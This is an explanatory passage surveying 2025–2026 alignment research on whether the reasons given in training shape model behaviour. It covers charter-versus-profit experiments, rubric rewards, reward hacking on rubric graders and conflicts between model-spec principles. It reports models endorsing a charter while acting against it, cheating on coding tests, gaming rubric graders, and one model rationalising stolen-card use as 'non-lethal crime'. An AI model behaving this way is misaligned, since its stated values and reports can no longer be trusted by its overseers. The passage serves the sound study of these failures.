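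The documents did determine which motive the model followed. In new cases where the motives conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the AI chose profit over the charter. After this change, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

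This result is fairly reasonable, because "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits all but 164. The documents made the charter more likely at the start, which was enough to decide between rules that fit the examples equally well, but not to outweigh examples that contradicted it. Real preference data contain systematic errors, such as votes for persuasive falsehoods, and a small share of such errors could undo what the written reasons had taught.

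Explanations were also a weak substitute for examples. When training examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules, documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. In a version with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting the charter, but still chose the cheapest crew. The setting is simple and most conditions had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

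In *Shallow Beliefs* by Jose and Stastny (2026), the documents presented cheating on coding tests as a useful way to find flaws, and the model came to describe such cheating favourably. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned in general than a model that had never seen the documents. Putting the same message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misalignment.

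Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of giving reasons more directly. They taught a 20-billion-parameter model the same five rules in three versions. One gave no reason, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from a value. The models could cite the right reason when asked, but which version they were taught made little difference to honesty or misconduct, even after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

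The value in that experiment was loyalty to American interests, so the reason given for the rule against harm was that the world needed to trust American AI. A better reason might have worked better, and each version was trained only once. When asked about using stolen credit cards after the rule-breaking training, one model reasoned that its rule against serious harm did not apply because this was "non-lethal crime". The rule's wording had not changed, but the model now applied it to fewer cases.

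### Rewards built from written criteria

Developers can also put the reasons into the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The experiments used 89 of the criteria. To set the weights, the researchers had a model rank answers with the full constitution in its prompt, then chose the weights that best predicted those rankings.

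Under this design, the reward model can learn only from differences that some criterion records. In one test, a model recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person. The researchers altered more and more of the training labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently according to gender, but none for which gender got which job. The reward model therefore had no direct way to represent a preference for stereotypes, although it could still have learned one through a related criterion.

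Naming a behaviour as bad did not guarantee that it lowered the reward. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive when Gemma 3 12B supplied the rankings, near zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B. The fitting procedure uses a criterion only to predict which answers rank higher, regardless of whether it describes a virtue or a fault. If sycophantic answers win 60% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers, the best-fitting weight is ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41.

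Because the weight is visible, a developer can change it. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, and all three models' ratings of a text then depended less on whether a user claimed to like or dislike it. The researchers also fitted a version in which no undesirable behaviour may have a positive weight. In the example, this constraint would hold the weight at zero and raise the average loss from 0.673 to 0.693. The fit is slightly worse because the constraint deliberately overrules the labels on this point. People set the direction in which each criterion counts, and how much it counts is still learned from the labels.

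Anything missing from the rubric remains a gap. Gaebler and colleagues also did not test their rewards under strong optimisation, since they only picked the best of a fixed set of answers and trained on those. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on rubrics with criteria written for each question. When the grader newly marked a criterion as met, they checked that judgment against three stronger models. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

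Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric that rewards each point an answer mentions but has no criterion for false statements has the same kind of gap as a set of labels that omits something people care about.

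### Principles that conflict

The same good reasons can also support opposite verdicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, an internet provider asks whether to charge poor rural customers less. Claude Opus 4's response strongly favoured fairness, while GPT-4.1's emphasised profit. They tested twelve models from four developers, and on more than 70,000 requests some models favoured a value that others opposed.

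The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against the company's own Model Spec. All five broke at least one principle 5 to 13 times as often on the requests that divided models most. Many of these cases involved a conflict between principles. For example, the principle of assuming good intentions supports answering a risky question that may have a research purpose, while the safety rules support refusing. No answer could satisfy both, so a developer who trains a model on such cases has to choose between the principles or leave the choice to chance.

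Judges also disagreed about what the principles meant. Three language models judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a score of 0.42 means they agreed in about 71% of cases. The requests were artificial and designed to be hard, so ordinary requests should cause fewer disagreements.

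### Are the reasons underdetermined too?

Giving reasons answers part of the original argument. Goodman's test of entrenchment gave no way to choose between "smiles" and "fares well", but a person who gives a reason says which one they mean. If the model already has the right concept, as in the objection from pretraining, one sentence can identify that concept even when a million similar labels could not.

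But a reason is also an example the model has to generalise from. The same reason can fit several rules about when a word applies, and the model that found credit card fraud harmless enough chose a convenient one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar point about law, and argues that telling a model to be "just" does not settle what it will do in a new context. It recommends adding human decisions on varied cases to show what each principle means, so that principles and cases each narrow how the other is interpreted. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a model to apply whatever principles it receives, by pairing its training questions with many different constitutions, but the model still has to learn from examples what counts as applying a principle well.

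The stated reason may also be wrong. A rater who chose an answer for its confident tone may sincerely write that it was more accurate. The added reason makes the label look clearer but doesn't correct the mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude wrote the reasons, so any misunderstanding of the constitution could pass into the training data.

A model can also give a reason without acting on it. The model that quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew did so even in a simple task. A model could learn to write the explanation that a judge would approve of, much as the reporter in the diamond example could learn to report what a person would believe.

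Yudkowsky's example of ancient Greece shows that even sincere reasons can leave new cases unsettled. Suppose a machine learned about murder from the Greeks' reasons as well as their verdicts. One Greek thought murder was wrong because it takes away the victim's future, and another because only the gods may end a life. They agreed on every case they encountered. But the first reason permits switching off life support for a patient who will never wake, while the second may forbid it.
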